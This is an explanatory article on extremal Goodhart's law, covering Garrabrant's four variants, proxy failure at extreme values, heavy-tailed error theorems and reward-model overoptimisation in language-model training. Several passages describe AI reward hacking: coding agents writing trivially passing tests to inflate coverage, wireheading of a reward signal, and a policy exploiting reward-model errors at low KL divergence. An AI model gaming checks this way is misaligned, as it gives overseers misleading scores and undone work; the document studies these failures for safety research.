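# Extremal Goodhart and the worst-case behaviour of optimising systems

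## What is extremal Goodhart?

Extremal Goodhart is a way a measure can fail at its extreme values. The measure tracks a goal well in ordinary conditions, but stops tracking it when strong selection for the measure leads to conditions unlike those where people had checked the match. The name comes from Goodhart's law, a maxim about measures and targets that began in economics.

The standard example comes from *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who imagines choosing basketball players by height. Tall people tend to play better, and height helps directly, so a coach who knew only people's heights would do well to choose from among the tallest. But if the coach chose the tallest person on record, the player would be Robert Wadlow, who stood 2.72 m (8 ft 11.1 in) on 27 June 1940, according to Guinness World Records' *Tallest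 man ever*.

Wadlow would have struggled to play at all. Guinness World Records' *Robert Wadlow* recounts that his pituitary gland produced too much growth hormone and that he wore a metal brace to support his leg and ankle when he walked. He lacked feeling in his extremities, so he did not notice the brace rubbing against his skin. The rubbing caused a wound that became infected, and he died at 22, eighteen days after that last measurement.

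The coach could not have predicted the problem from data on ordinary heights. Wadlow's parents and siblings were of unremarkable height, but his own height came from an illness that also left him unable to play.

### Goal, proxy and error

The goal, written V, is what the designer of a selection process wants and cannot measure or write down exactly. The proxy, U, is the measure that the process optimises in place of the goal. The error, X, is the difference between the two, so that

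U = V + X.

For the coach, V is playing ability, U is the ability predicted from height, and X is the error in that prediction. For a typical tall player, X is modest. For Wadlow, U is enormous and V is close to zero, so X is almost all of U.

X is defined as U minus V, so the equation holds without any assumptions about the world. If X is random noise of about the same size everywhere, choosing a high U is imperfect but sensible. Extremal Goodhart concerns cases where X behaves differently at very high U than it did in the range people observed.

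*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes this for any system with a range of possible states, where each state s has a goal value V(s) and a proxy value U(s). Whoever controls the system cannot act on V(s), so they pick a threshold c and allow only states where U(s) is at least c. Raising c is a simple way to increase optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for high proxy values.

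Later authors describe the pressure similarly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) keeps only the top fraction of proxy values and lets that fraction shrink towards zero. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) raise the proxy threshold as far as it can go and examine the average goal value among the cases that remain. Searching through more candidates has a similar effect. A coach who picks the tallest of ten men, and then the tallest of ten million, uses the same proxy both times but applies far more pressure the second time. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the problem especially serious for artificial intelligence (AI) because the effect's importance depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, and AI adds to that power.

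### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came through Keith Hoskin in 1996 and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

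Neither wording gives a mechanism. Garrabrant proposed that there are at least four, and basketball supplies an example of each:

- Regressional: selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so the winner's V is predictably lower than its U. A random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably play worse than the best player, whose height Garrabrant gave as only 6 ft 3 in.
- Extremal: worlds with an extreme proxy value differ from the ordinary worlds where people saw proxy and goal agree. This is Wadlow.
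- Causal: proxy and goal go together, but the proxy does not cause the goal, so pushing the proxy up leaves the goal where it was. Someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: choosing by a proxy gives other people a reason to make high proxy values serve their own goals. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

### What the definition covers

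A "world" in Garrabrant's definition is any state of affairs that the selection process might select. Garrabrant gives two reasons why the correlation between U and V may not hold in worlds where U is very large. First, patterns tend to break along simple dividing lines, and "U is very large" is one. Second, such worlds are rare in ordinary data. In a sample of a million men, a single Wadlow barely changes the correlation between height and skill, so a very large U can coincide with a small V without noticeably weakening the overall correlation.

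Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same failure in terms of the selection process, which pushes the system into "a region where old relationships no longer hold". They say this can occur because the proxy rests on a model too simple for the wider range, or because the relationship itself changes past some boundary.

Some recent authors use "extremal" more loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the four variants to AI agents that write software, calls a failure extremal when optimising the proxy past a threshold makes the true objective worse. Its example is the instruction to maximise test coverage, the share of a program that its tests run. An agent can satisfy this instruction with tests that pass trivially and check none of the program's logic. This definition identifies the failure by its result, whereas Garrabrant's identifies it by its cause, a change of conditions.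 V can also fall back under pressure without such a change, because the error is heavy-tailed (very large errors are too common). Garrabrant's narrower definition is more useful for working out what to do about a failure.

When regressional Goodhart is the only problem, the option with the largest U is still the best bet. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped) with the same spread. An option whose U is 10 points above average will then have a V only 5 points above average, on average. That is still better on average than any option with a lower U, however far out the search goes. Under extremal Goodhart, a higher U may come with a lower V beyond some point, in which case the coach would do better to choose very tall players than the tallest ones.

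Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the proxy. Garrabrant's test for it is to pick out a world where the proxy U is already high, instead of forcing U up, and see whether the problem goes away. If it does, the problem was causal. In Wadlow's case the problem remains even though the coach did nothing to make him tall and only found him on a list, so selection alone is enough to produce extremal Goodhart.

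Extremal Goodhart can also occur without an adversary. Garrabrant's example is the human taste for sugar, which evolved when sugar was scarcer and was correlated with nutrition and survival. People who can now get as much sugar as they like eat too much and become less healthy, even if nobody is trying to exploit them. An adversary can make the problem worse, and may deliberately target extreme proxy values because manipulating a few worlds with such values is easier than manipulating all worlds at once. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants of Goodhart's law often occur together.

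### The same terms in AI systems

Much of the experimental evidence about overoptimised proxies comes from language models, and it relies on four technical terms.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. RLHF Book's *Definitions*, the glossary of a textbook on training models with human feedback, calls this distribution a policy. The base policy is one that has not yet been optimised against the proxy, and developers use it as the system's starting point or as a comparison.

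Developers want helpful and accurate replies, but checking for these qualities takes careful human work. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that they therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people prefer. The reward model learns from human judgements, typically choices between two replies, and its score for any new reply serves as U. In *Lecture 9*, part of a course that accompanies the same textbook, Lambert calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy", because the model only approximates the data and the data only partly captures what people want.

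*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates extremal Goodhart with a hypothetical reward model trained on data in which longer replies are always better. The model learns that longer is better without limit. Outside the range of that data, extra length stops helping, but the score keeps rising. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimised policies write very long replies even when a short one would have been preferable. Selecting for length can also lead to causal Goodhart. If informative replies happen to be both long and good, selecting for length makes replies longer but no more informative.

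Best-of-n is perhaps the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The developer draws n replies from the base policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means more optimisation pressure, but even a small n can be very useful. OpenAI reports that keeping the best of four replies significantly improved human ratings of WebGPT, its early model for answering questions by browsing the web.

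KL divergence measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the base policy. Write Q(x) for the probability that the base policy gives to a reply x, and P(x) for the probability after optimisation. Then

KL = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible replies. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a KL divergence of zero. If the new policy samples as the base policy does, but only from a set of replies that the base policy would hit with probability p, the divergence is −log p, so restricting a policy to its top 1 per cent of replies costs about 4.6 nats.

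For best-of-n the formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, provided that no two replies tie. The table gives some values.

| Replies drawn (n) | KL divergence from the base policy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Beyond the first few replies, each further nat of optimisation takes nearly three times as many samples. Developers who want more optimisation usually turn to reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself so that its replies score higher.

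KL divergence works well for tracking one method as optimisation pressure rises, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare different methods. A policy can drift in ways that raise the divergence without affecting the proxy or the goal. A very small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially while the divergence stays low, so a low divergence alone does not show that a system still behaves as it used to.

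### Average, optimised and worst-case behaviour

People who call a system safe may mean different things. Suppose one in a million of a base policy's replies would do serious harm, and the reward model scores those replies highest.

The system's average performance is the mean of V over the base policy's replies. One bad reply in a million hardly changes this mean unless the harm is enormous, and a test of several thousand replies would very probably include no bad ones.

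Under strong optimisation, the relevant figure is the mean of V among the selected replies. Best-of-1,000 would return a harmful reply about once in a thousand uses, and best-of-60,000 about 6 per cent of the time. These rates depend on where the reward model's errors lie. If the model had scored the harmful replies below all others, the same search would have almost eliminated them.

The system's worst case is the lowest V it could produce on any input, or in any situation, within a stated set. Here it is the harmful reply, however the reward model scores it, because any possible outcome counts, no matter how unlikely. Extremal Goodhart, a failure under strong optimisation, is relevant to the worst case because a hard search for high proxy values can make an outcome common that the base policy would almost never have produced.

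## Why does a proxy that works in ordinary conditions fail at the extreme?

Manheim and Garrabrant attribute extremal Goodhart to either model insufficiency, where the proxy is too simple a model of the true relationship, or a change of regime, where that relationship itself changes.

### Model insufficiency

People simplify a proxy because they have too few observations to find the true relationship, or because they prefer a simple measure. In either case

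U(s) = V(s) + X(s),

where the error X(s) is not random noise. It depends on the state s, and it can be small in every state that people have observed and very large elsewhere.

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a curve fitted with too few terms. An analyst may fit a straight line to some data because the higher-order terms, such as squares and cubes, are small over the observed range. Suppose the goal is V = s − s²/100 and every observation has s between 0 and 5. The squared term never exceeds 0.25 in that range, so the line U = s fits well. But V peaks at 25 when s is 50, returns to 0 when s is 100, and then becomes negative. U keeps rising, so anyone who selects hard for U will go well past s = 50.

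The analyst could have detected the curve with enough precise observations between 0 and 5, so Manheim and Garrabrant attribute this kind of error to simplification. They add that the exact form of a relationship is often harder to detect from observations over a limited range. They think most cases arise because people approximate a complex system using observations from before anyone optimised it.

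Proxies learned from data have the same weakness. *Take Goodhart Seriously* points out that a finite set of training examples determines the learned objective for only some possible inputs. For the rest, the score depends on how the model happens to generalise.

Testing real objects instead of a model does not remove the problem. Manheim's *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* (2019) describes a hypothetical engineer who builds each candidate rocket and watches whether it flies. Lighter rockets are cheaper, so the search keeps removing weight from the structure. Eventually this creates a specific weakness that none of the tests would expose, and the rocket that looked excellent in practice fails in a situation nobody tried.

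### Change of regime

For a change of regime, Manheim and Garrabrant use a formula with a break in it. In the notation used here, it is

V = U − X₁ where U ≤ a,

V = U − X₂ where U > a.

An analyst whose data all come from below a can learn X₁ perfectly and still know nothing about X₂.

An instrument that measures wind speed may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. If an instrument rated to 50 metres per second shows 50 in any stronger wind, some places with a reading of 50 will have winds of 70. Damage there will be far worse than an engineer would predict from the damage at lower readings.

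In the second example, the instrument works properly but the physical process changes. Wind speed varies with height in one way within the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the ground affects the wind, and in a different way above it. Someone who learned the correct rule near the ground and used it to choose ever greater heights would do well up to the top of the layer, but beyond that the rule would no longer hold.

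The formula doesn't specify the size or direction of the change. In the instrument example, the proxy reads too low rather than too high. If X₁ and X₂ are fixed amounts, V drops once at a and then rises with U again, so a hard enough search could recover the loss. V keeps falling only if the slope changes too. It does in Manheim's example of filling a cup by getting the water close to the top, because any water added after the cup is full spills.

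More or better data from the ordinary range can fix model insufficiency but not a change of regime. Either problem can exist despite a good fit in that range, so an analyst often cannot tell which one to expect at the extreme.

### A worked example with a boundary

Garrabrant gave an abstract example in which the regime changes because some combinations of values are impossible. The proxy U and the goal V are correlated and normally distributed, but only points inside a circle can exist. Suppose U and V each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the circle has a radius of 5, so U² + V² cannot exceed 25.

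The circle makes no difference over most of the range. The average V at a given U is 0.8U, and individual points scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 0.6. The line meets the circle at about U = 3.9 and V = 3.1. Beyond that point the line lies outside the circle, where no points can exist. The highest possible V is √(25 − U²), which falls to 0 as U approaches 5.

| U | V on the old trend (0.8U) | Highest V the circle allows | Average V inside the circle |
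|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

The average levels off slightly before U = 3.9 because the circle first cuts off the points with unusually high V.

Suppose someone draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest U. At first, drawing more points improves both U and V. As the number of draws grows without limit, the chosen point approaches the one where U is 5 and V is 0. By then the correlation no longer matters, and the boundary alone determines which point is chosen.

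### Why weak optimisation gives no warning

An engineer who tested this proxy before relying on it would find nothing wrong. The circle excludes only about one draw in 5,000, so the correlation in a sample would be almost exactly 0.8. Without the circle, about one draw in 20,000 would have U above 3.9. The circle removes nearly three-quarters of those, leaving about one in 80,000.

A cautious trial would be just as reassuring, because the average V rises from about 1.2 for the best of 10 draws to 2.0 for the best of 100 and 2.5 for the best of 1,000. Each result is a reason to search harder, but V peaks at about 2.7 around 10,000 draws and falls to 2.4 by a million.

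That decline is gentle only because random sampling reaches the edge so slowly. About one draw in 140 million has U above 4.5. Practical methods are much faster. At each step, gradient descent, the standard way to train AI models, finds the small change that would most improve the score and makes it. In this example, such a method could reach the edge in a few steps.

For this reason *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* rejects search time as a sign of danger. A long search may mean only that the problem is hard or the method inefficient. Better signs are unusually large or small inputs and a proxy value that is extreme compared with most of the available options, especially one on a tall, narrow peak.

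In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call extremal Goodhart "especially scary" because the change can be sharp and come with little or no warning. They relate the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation, which is estimating values between observed points, and extrapolation, which is estimating values beyond them.

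Regressional error lies within the observed range, so people can measure it from data and correct for it. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, the goal V has a variance of 1, and the proxy equals V plus or minus 10, with even odds. Although the noise is ten times larger than the normal spread of V, a proxy value of 10.5 almost certainly means that V is 0.5, since the alternative is 20.5. Anyone who knows how the noise behaves can remove nearly all of it.

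No such correction is available for a range that nobody has observed. In principle a Bayesian estimate would help, because it weighs each possible error by its prior probability, the probability assigned before seeing the evidence. But the prior would have to give enough weight to whatever might go wrong in that range. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that people can rely on this when a strong search has selected the proposals for scoring well under that same prior. They think human judgement would fail in the same conditions, so a machine that shared human values perfectly could still have this problem.

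Any forecast beyond the data can go wrong, but Garrabrant counts the failure as Goodhart's law only when someone's optimising has made the proxy so large that conditions are new. An ordinary forecaster who extrapolates may happen to land where the old pattern still holds, but an optimiser is less likely to, because it selects the states where the proxy is highest, and in those states the proxy is often an overestimate.

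### The reverse Goodhart problem

None of this proves that V must fall. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, argues in *The reverse Goodhart problem* that people often run two claims together. One is that maximising U raises V by less than maximising V directly would, which is trivially true. The other is that under strong optimisation V rises more slowly and eventually falls, which depends on the goal. For any goal V that behaves in this way, Armstrong constructs another goal that does the opposite:

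V′ = 2U − V.

Since V = U − X, this means that V′ = U + X. The two goals differ only in the sign of the error. In ordinary conditions X is small, and U is a good proxy for both. In the earlier straight-line example, V′ would be s + s²/100. At s = 5 the two goals are 4.75 and 5.25, which might be impossible to distinguish in noisy data. At s = 100, V is 0 and V′ is 200. So we cannot tell from a good match in ordinary conditions alone whether strong optimisation will be disastrous or better than expected.

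Armstrong also gives a less artificial example. Someone who wants the highest total or average welfare might use the welfare of the worst-off as a cautious proxy. If the two measures agree in ordinary conditions, raising the proxy could raise total welfare by even more.

Readers of the post objected that V′ is a cheat, because nobody can define it without choosing U first. Armstrong replied that the relationship is symmetric, since V is also 2U − V′, and that something specific about human values must explain why people expect the bad case rather than the good one. The algebra is symmetric, but people normally have a goal before they look for a way to measure it, so the objection still has some merit.

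Another reader tried to repair Goodhart's law by stating it as a default. Two quantities are unrelated unless there is a good reason for them to be related. A powerful optimiser will usually go far outside ordinary conditions, and a match between U and V in ordinary conditions is not in itself a good reason to expect one there. So V should fall back towards its average.

The reader's example is gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, as a proxy for human flourishing. The only reason to expect the two to stay correlated under extreme conditions is that they are correlated now. By contrast, GDP and "twice GDP minus human flourishing" have GDP in common, which is a good reason to expect them to stay correlated. Some correlations rest on physical law and hold much more widely. For example, an object's mass would still track the number of protons and neutrons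 inside it if someone made the mass very large, at least until the object became a black hole.

The repaired version explains why V would lose its gains, but it explains why V would fall below its starting value only if that value was already better than average. *Constructing Goodhart* explains how V can fall below its starting value in other cases, using the old story of Soviet nail factories that officials judged by the number of nails they made. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Number is a fine proxy for deciding how many machines to run, because extra machines do not affect size or strength. It is a bad proxy for choosing the mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails by making each nail smaller.

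Even then, harm depends on the starting point. A factory with a randomly chosen mould is as likely to make nails that are too big as too small, and if they are too big to be useful, a smaller mould is an improvement. But managers of real factories have usually already made the improvements that have no downside. That leaves the factory at a Pareto optimum, where improving one measure always worsens another. Making more nails from that point always reduces their size or strength. This may still help for a while, for example if the nails had been made to an unnecessarily high standard, but eventually the losses outweigh the gains.

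The philosopher Sven Neth gives a numerical example of the same dependence in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the example, people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally, but can measure only happiness. Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. Maximising happiness alone drives beauty to zero and leaves a total of about 4.25. This is a serious loss for people who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small improvement for people who started with 2 of each, a total of 4.

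Neth then gives a sufficient condition for harm, called Actual Balance. It holds when at least one thing the proxy leaves out is currently above its minimum, and reducing it to that minimum would make matters worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Together with a theorem about resource trade-offs, this condition implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but if its papers lose all significance, no number of them will make up for the loss.

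The answer to Armstrong is therefore that people care about several things, that these things compete for resources, and that more of one cannot make up for losing another entirely. This is plausible for broad goals such as welfare or good research, but much less so for narrow physical ones.

Armstrong (2019) had already reached a similar view in *When Goodharting is optimal*, which describes a robot that is unsure which of two squares will earn it a reward. If it never sees the rewards, its best policy is to go to the more likely square and stay there. This single-minded behaviour looks like a Goodhart failure, but it is the right choice given what the robot knows. Armstrong argues that people fear such results because they implicitly know something important about the goal that they have not managed to specify.

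### Is extremal Goodhart a separate kind of failure?

According to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, regressional Goodhart is not an example of Goodhart's law at all. Suppose that taller basketball players are better on average across the whole range of heights. Height was an imperfect measure of ability before the coach began selecting for it, and it is no worse among seven-footers, so it has not stopped being a good measure. On this view, it would be better to keep the name “Goodhart's law” for failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation produces.

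Manheim replied that the later paper with Garrabrant had clarified several of these points. That paper connects regressional Goodhart to "tails come apart", meaning that the option with the highest U is seldom the one with the highest V. It also divides extremal Goodhart into the two routes described above. But it defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and steady noise does not obviously cause such a collapse. The critique seems right about the wording, but this matters little for extremal Goodhart, which fits either definition.

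A reader of Garrabrant's original post asked whether extremal Goodhart was just a special case of regressional Goodhart. Garrabrant answered that it was not, though the two are hard to separate completely because regressional error is always present. In the circle example, a very hard search makes V worse, whereas without the circle V would fall short of U but keep rising with it, however hard the search.

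A falling V is not a reliable test, however. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that heavy-tailed error can also make hard optimisation unwise, even if the error is independent of the goal. A better test is whether the error behaves the same way throughout the range. Manheim and Garrabrant apply something like this to a proxy with an extra cause that its designers overlooked. If the extra cause varies in the same way as the error the designers had already allowed for, it only makes regressional Goodhart worse. If it varies differently, the result is model insufficiency, and if its effect is nonlinear, the result is a change of regime.

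Labels are also hard to apply to particular cases. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes an AI agent that is told to make a program fast and, under hard optimisation, writes fast code that is impossible to maintain. The paper classifies this as "regressional", but Garrabrant's definitions would make it extremal, because speed and quality go together under normal effort and stop doing so under hard optimisation.

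Demski and Garrabrant also have trouble classifying wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task. It could be extremal, because typical actions do not tamper with the signal while the highest-scoring ones do. It could also be causal, because the system's intervention breaks the link between reward and good behaviour. They leave open whether wireheading is one of the four variants or a fifth.

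They are more definite about the order in which the variants tend to appear as optimisation gets stronger: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. A designer who has corrected for noise and then seen the proxy work well may not yet have optimised hard enough for the other variants to appear.

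## When does more optimisation help, and when does it harm?

Whether harder selection for the proxy raises the goal depends largely on how often very large errors occur and whether they occur more often when V is low. Researchers have studied both factors by treating V and X as random variables and working out what happens to V as selection for a high U becomes stricter.

### Heavy and light tails

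The tail of X is the probability P(X > x) that X exceeds a large number x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call X heavy-tailed if

e^(ax) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every a > 0.

Since e^(ax) grows exponentially, this holds only when the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws such as P(X > x) = x⁻³ and the log-normal distribution are heavy-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed. The exponential distribution, where P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ, is also light-tailed, but it lies on the boundary and some of the results below fail for it.

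The three distributions differ greatly far from the average. Under the power law, an error above 20 is 8 times rarer than an error above 10. Under the exponential distribution it is about 22,000 times rarer, and under the standard normal distribution more than 10⁶⁵ times rarer.

### Selecting above a threshold

Suppose V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error X is independent of V. A selection process keeps every option whose U is at least t. The table shows the average V of the options it keeps, E[V | U ≥ t], for three kinds of error.

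| Threshold t | Normal error, variance 1 | Exponential error, tail e⁻ˣ | Power-law error, tail x⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

With normal error, the average V keeps rising with the threshold t and is about t/2 when t is high. With exponential error, the average levels off at 1. With power-law error, it peaks at about 1.3, when the process keeps roughly the top tenth of options, and then falls back towards 0, its value before any selection. When t is high, this average is close to 3/t.

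The effect of more optimisation depends on how much a higher V improves an option's chance of reaching the threshold. To reach a threshold of 10, an option with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9, while an option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10. With normal error, the first option is about 15,000 times as likely to reach the threshold, so selection strongly favours it. With power-law error, it is only 1.37 times as likely, and at a threshold of 100 its advantage shrinks to 3 per cent. With exponential error, it is 2.7 times as likely at either threshold, which is why V neither rises nor falls as the threshold rises.

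Power-law error also makes high proxy values much easier to find. About one option in 940 has a U of at least 10, compared with one in 1.3 trillion when the error is normal. An engineer who reached 10 after a thousand tries might think they were making rapid progress, although nearly all of the score would be error.

### Four possible outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises towards the highest possible U.

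| Outcome | Average V among the selected options | Correlation between U and V among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to the highest possible V | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to the highest possible V | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of the highest possible V | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to the lowest possible V | Not part of the definition |

In the example above, normal error is benign. U becomes useless for ranking the options that pass the threshold, but raising the threshold still raises V. Exponential and power-law errors are both weak. By definition, every strong case is also weak, so the label "weak" is only informative for cases that are not strong.

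The paper's model section defines the goal as the proxy plus the error, but its results define the proxy as the goal plus the error, which matches U = V + X. Under the model section's definition, a large positive error would mean that the proxy was too low, and the conclusions about heavy upper tails would not follow.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) defines "weak" and "strong" differently, by the correlation between U and V among the top scorers. Weak means a correlation near zero, and strong means a negative one. By that definition the power-law example is strong, even though V only returns to its starting average.

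The correlation turns negative because worse options need larger errors to pass the threshold, and the larger the error needed, the more the actual error exceeds it on average. With a tail of x⁻³, errors above any level x average 1.5x. Among options that pass a threshold of 10, those with V = 0 therefore have an average U of 15, while those with V = 1 have an average U of 14.5.

### When goal and error are independent

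Kwa and colleagues prove six theorems about U = V + X. Theorems 5 and 6 generalise the threshold example and assume that V and X are independent.

Theorem 6 shows that if the error is light-tailed and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit with t. Light-tailed here means that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) falls to zero as t grows, which is true of normal error but not of exponential error. For any level c, the proof compares options with V below c to options with V above c + 1. The better options can reach the threshold with an error at least one unit smaller, which is far more likely when the threshold is high. The share of selected options with V below c therefore falls to zero as t rises, however high c is.

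Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error and has three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high value. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. In practice it means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost always huge by itself.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by a sufficient margin: for some p > 1, tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) falls to zero.

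Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V], the average without selection. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the average ends up no lower than at the start.

The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges and shows that none of them prevents the average from approaching E[V]. Very negative values are rare, and they need an even larger error X to reach the threshold. For values near the middle, the tail of X is so flat that selection hardly changes their relative frequencies. V and X are unlikely to both be moderately large, because a huge total usually comes from one huge part. V has a lighter tail than X, so it is much less likely to reach the threshold almost on its own.

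Kwa and colleagues checked these results with simulated best-of-n, for n from 1 to 65,536. They gave V twice the standard deviation of X wherever X had one, so that most of the ordinary variation in U came from the goal. With normal error, V rose steadily with n. They also ran six combinations of goal and heavy-tailed error, using either log-normal or Student t error. In five, V started to decline at an n of about 100 to 1,000, and in the sixth it peaked at a much larger n. With Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, V never rose significantly above zero.

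El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated how far selection can go before it starts to cause problems. For a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a power-law error, they suggest keeping at least a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between U and V before selection. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 justifies narrowing the options only to the top half, and 0.99 to the top 14 per cent. Keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal and error are both normally distributed, however, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until selection keeps fewer than about one option in 50 billion.

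The rule is too cautious for some other goals. If V also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When V has the heavier tail, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1, because a very large U then usually means a very large V. When X has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, but in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations this happened only when selection kept about one option in four million.

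They could not solve the case of an evenly spread goal with log-normal error. Their numerical results show V rising, falling and then rising again to a new high, a result they treat with caution. The conditions of Theorem 5 hold in this case, so any second rise must eventually reverse.

### Large errors at a small KL divergence

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning often penalise KL divergence from the base policy. They maximise E[U] − β · KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Theorems 1 to 4 concern how far U and V can move for a given KL divergence.

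Theorem 1 starts from any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean. However high a mean someone asks for, and however small a KL divergence they allow, some distribution P satisfies both. To construct P, choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of values above t to c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. A probability of c/t on values above t adds at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is roughly

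(c/t) · log( (c/t) / Q(X > t) ).

For a heavy tail, −log Q(X > t) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to nothing as t rises.

With the earlier tail x⁻³ and c = 100, an error above a million normally has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising this to 1 in 10,000 adds about 100 to the mean proxy if the errors are close to a million, and requires a KL divergence of only about 0.003 nats. The gain is nearer 150 if the policy keeps the natural spread of errors above a million, since these average 1.5 million. Rarer, larger errors can produce the same gain with even less divergence.

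| Size of error | Original probability | Raised probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 10 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 100 | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 1 in 10 million | 0.000005 |

If the proxy were standard normal, raising its mean by 100 would cost at least 100²/2, or 5,000 nats.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about choosing from a list. Suppose n options have independent errors with the tail e^(−√x). With probability 1/log n, a rule picks the option with the largest error, and otherwise it picks at random. Its KL divergence from a purely random choice stays below about 1 nat however long the list is, but the average error of the chosen option grows roughly in proportion to log n.

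Theorem 2 gives the opposite result to Theorem 1 when Q is light-tailed. A limit on KL divergence then also limits the mean, which returns to its original value as the divergence falls to zero. The proof finds the way to raise the mean with the least divergence, which is to multiply the probability of each value v by a factor proportional to e^(v/λ) for some constant λ. With a light tail and a small enough divergence, the resulting mean is finite. For a standard normal V, a divergence of d nats can move the mean by at most √(2d), so the 0.003 nats in the example can move it by at most about 0.08.

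Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 from distributions of scores to language models. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the reward model scores only the finished text. We can build the new policy by reweighting whole replies by a factor that depends only on their score, then working out the next-token probabilities that would produce this new distribution of replies. Replies with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and original policies is no larger than the KL divergence between their score distributions.

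Together, these theorems imply that if U is heavy-tailed because of its error and V is light-tailed, there are policies extremely close to the base policy with an arbitrarily high mean U and almost the same mean V. A training run that reached such a policy would look successful, because the KL divergence would be low and the reward would be rising.

These theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the divergence would more likely rise together, which might let V rise too. They are more worried about training that puts a fixed limit on the divergence. They argue that a policy can raise its proxy reward by improving the quality of its replies, exploiting errors more often, or exploiting larger errors. Once the errors are very large, exploiting them less often would reduce the proxy reward a lot,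 whereas lowering quality would reduce it only a little. The policy therefore has an incentive to use the allowed divergence to exploit errors.

They also produced the failure in a small experiment by training Pythia 1B, an open language model, with a reward model's score standing in for V. The proxy was this score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the replies were still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later replies repeated it very many times, and the proxy passed one billion, even though the training software was adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence near a target. Clipping the rewards (capping very high and very low scores) would have prevented this.

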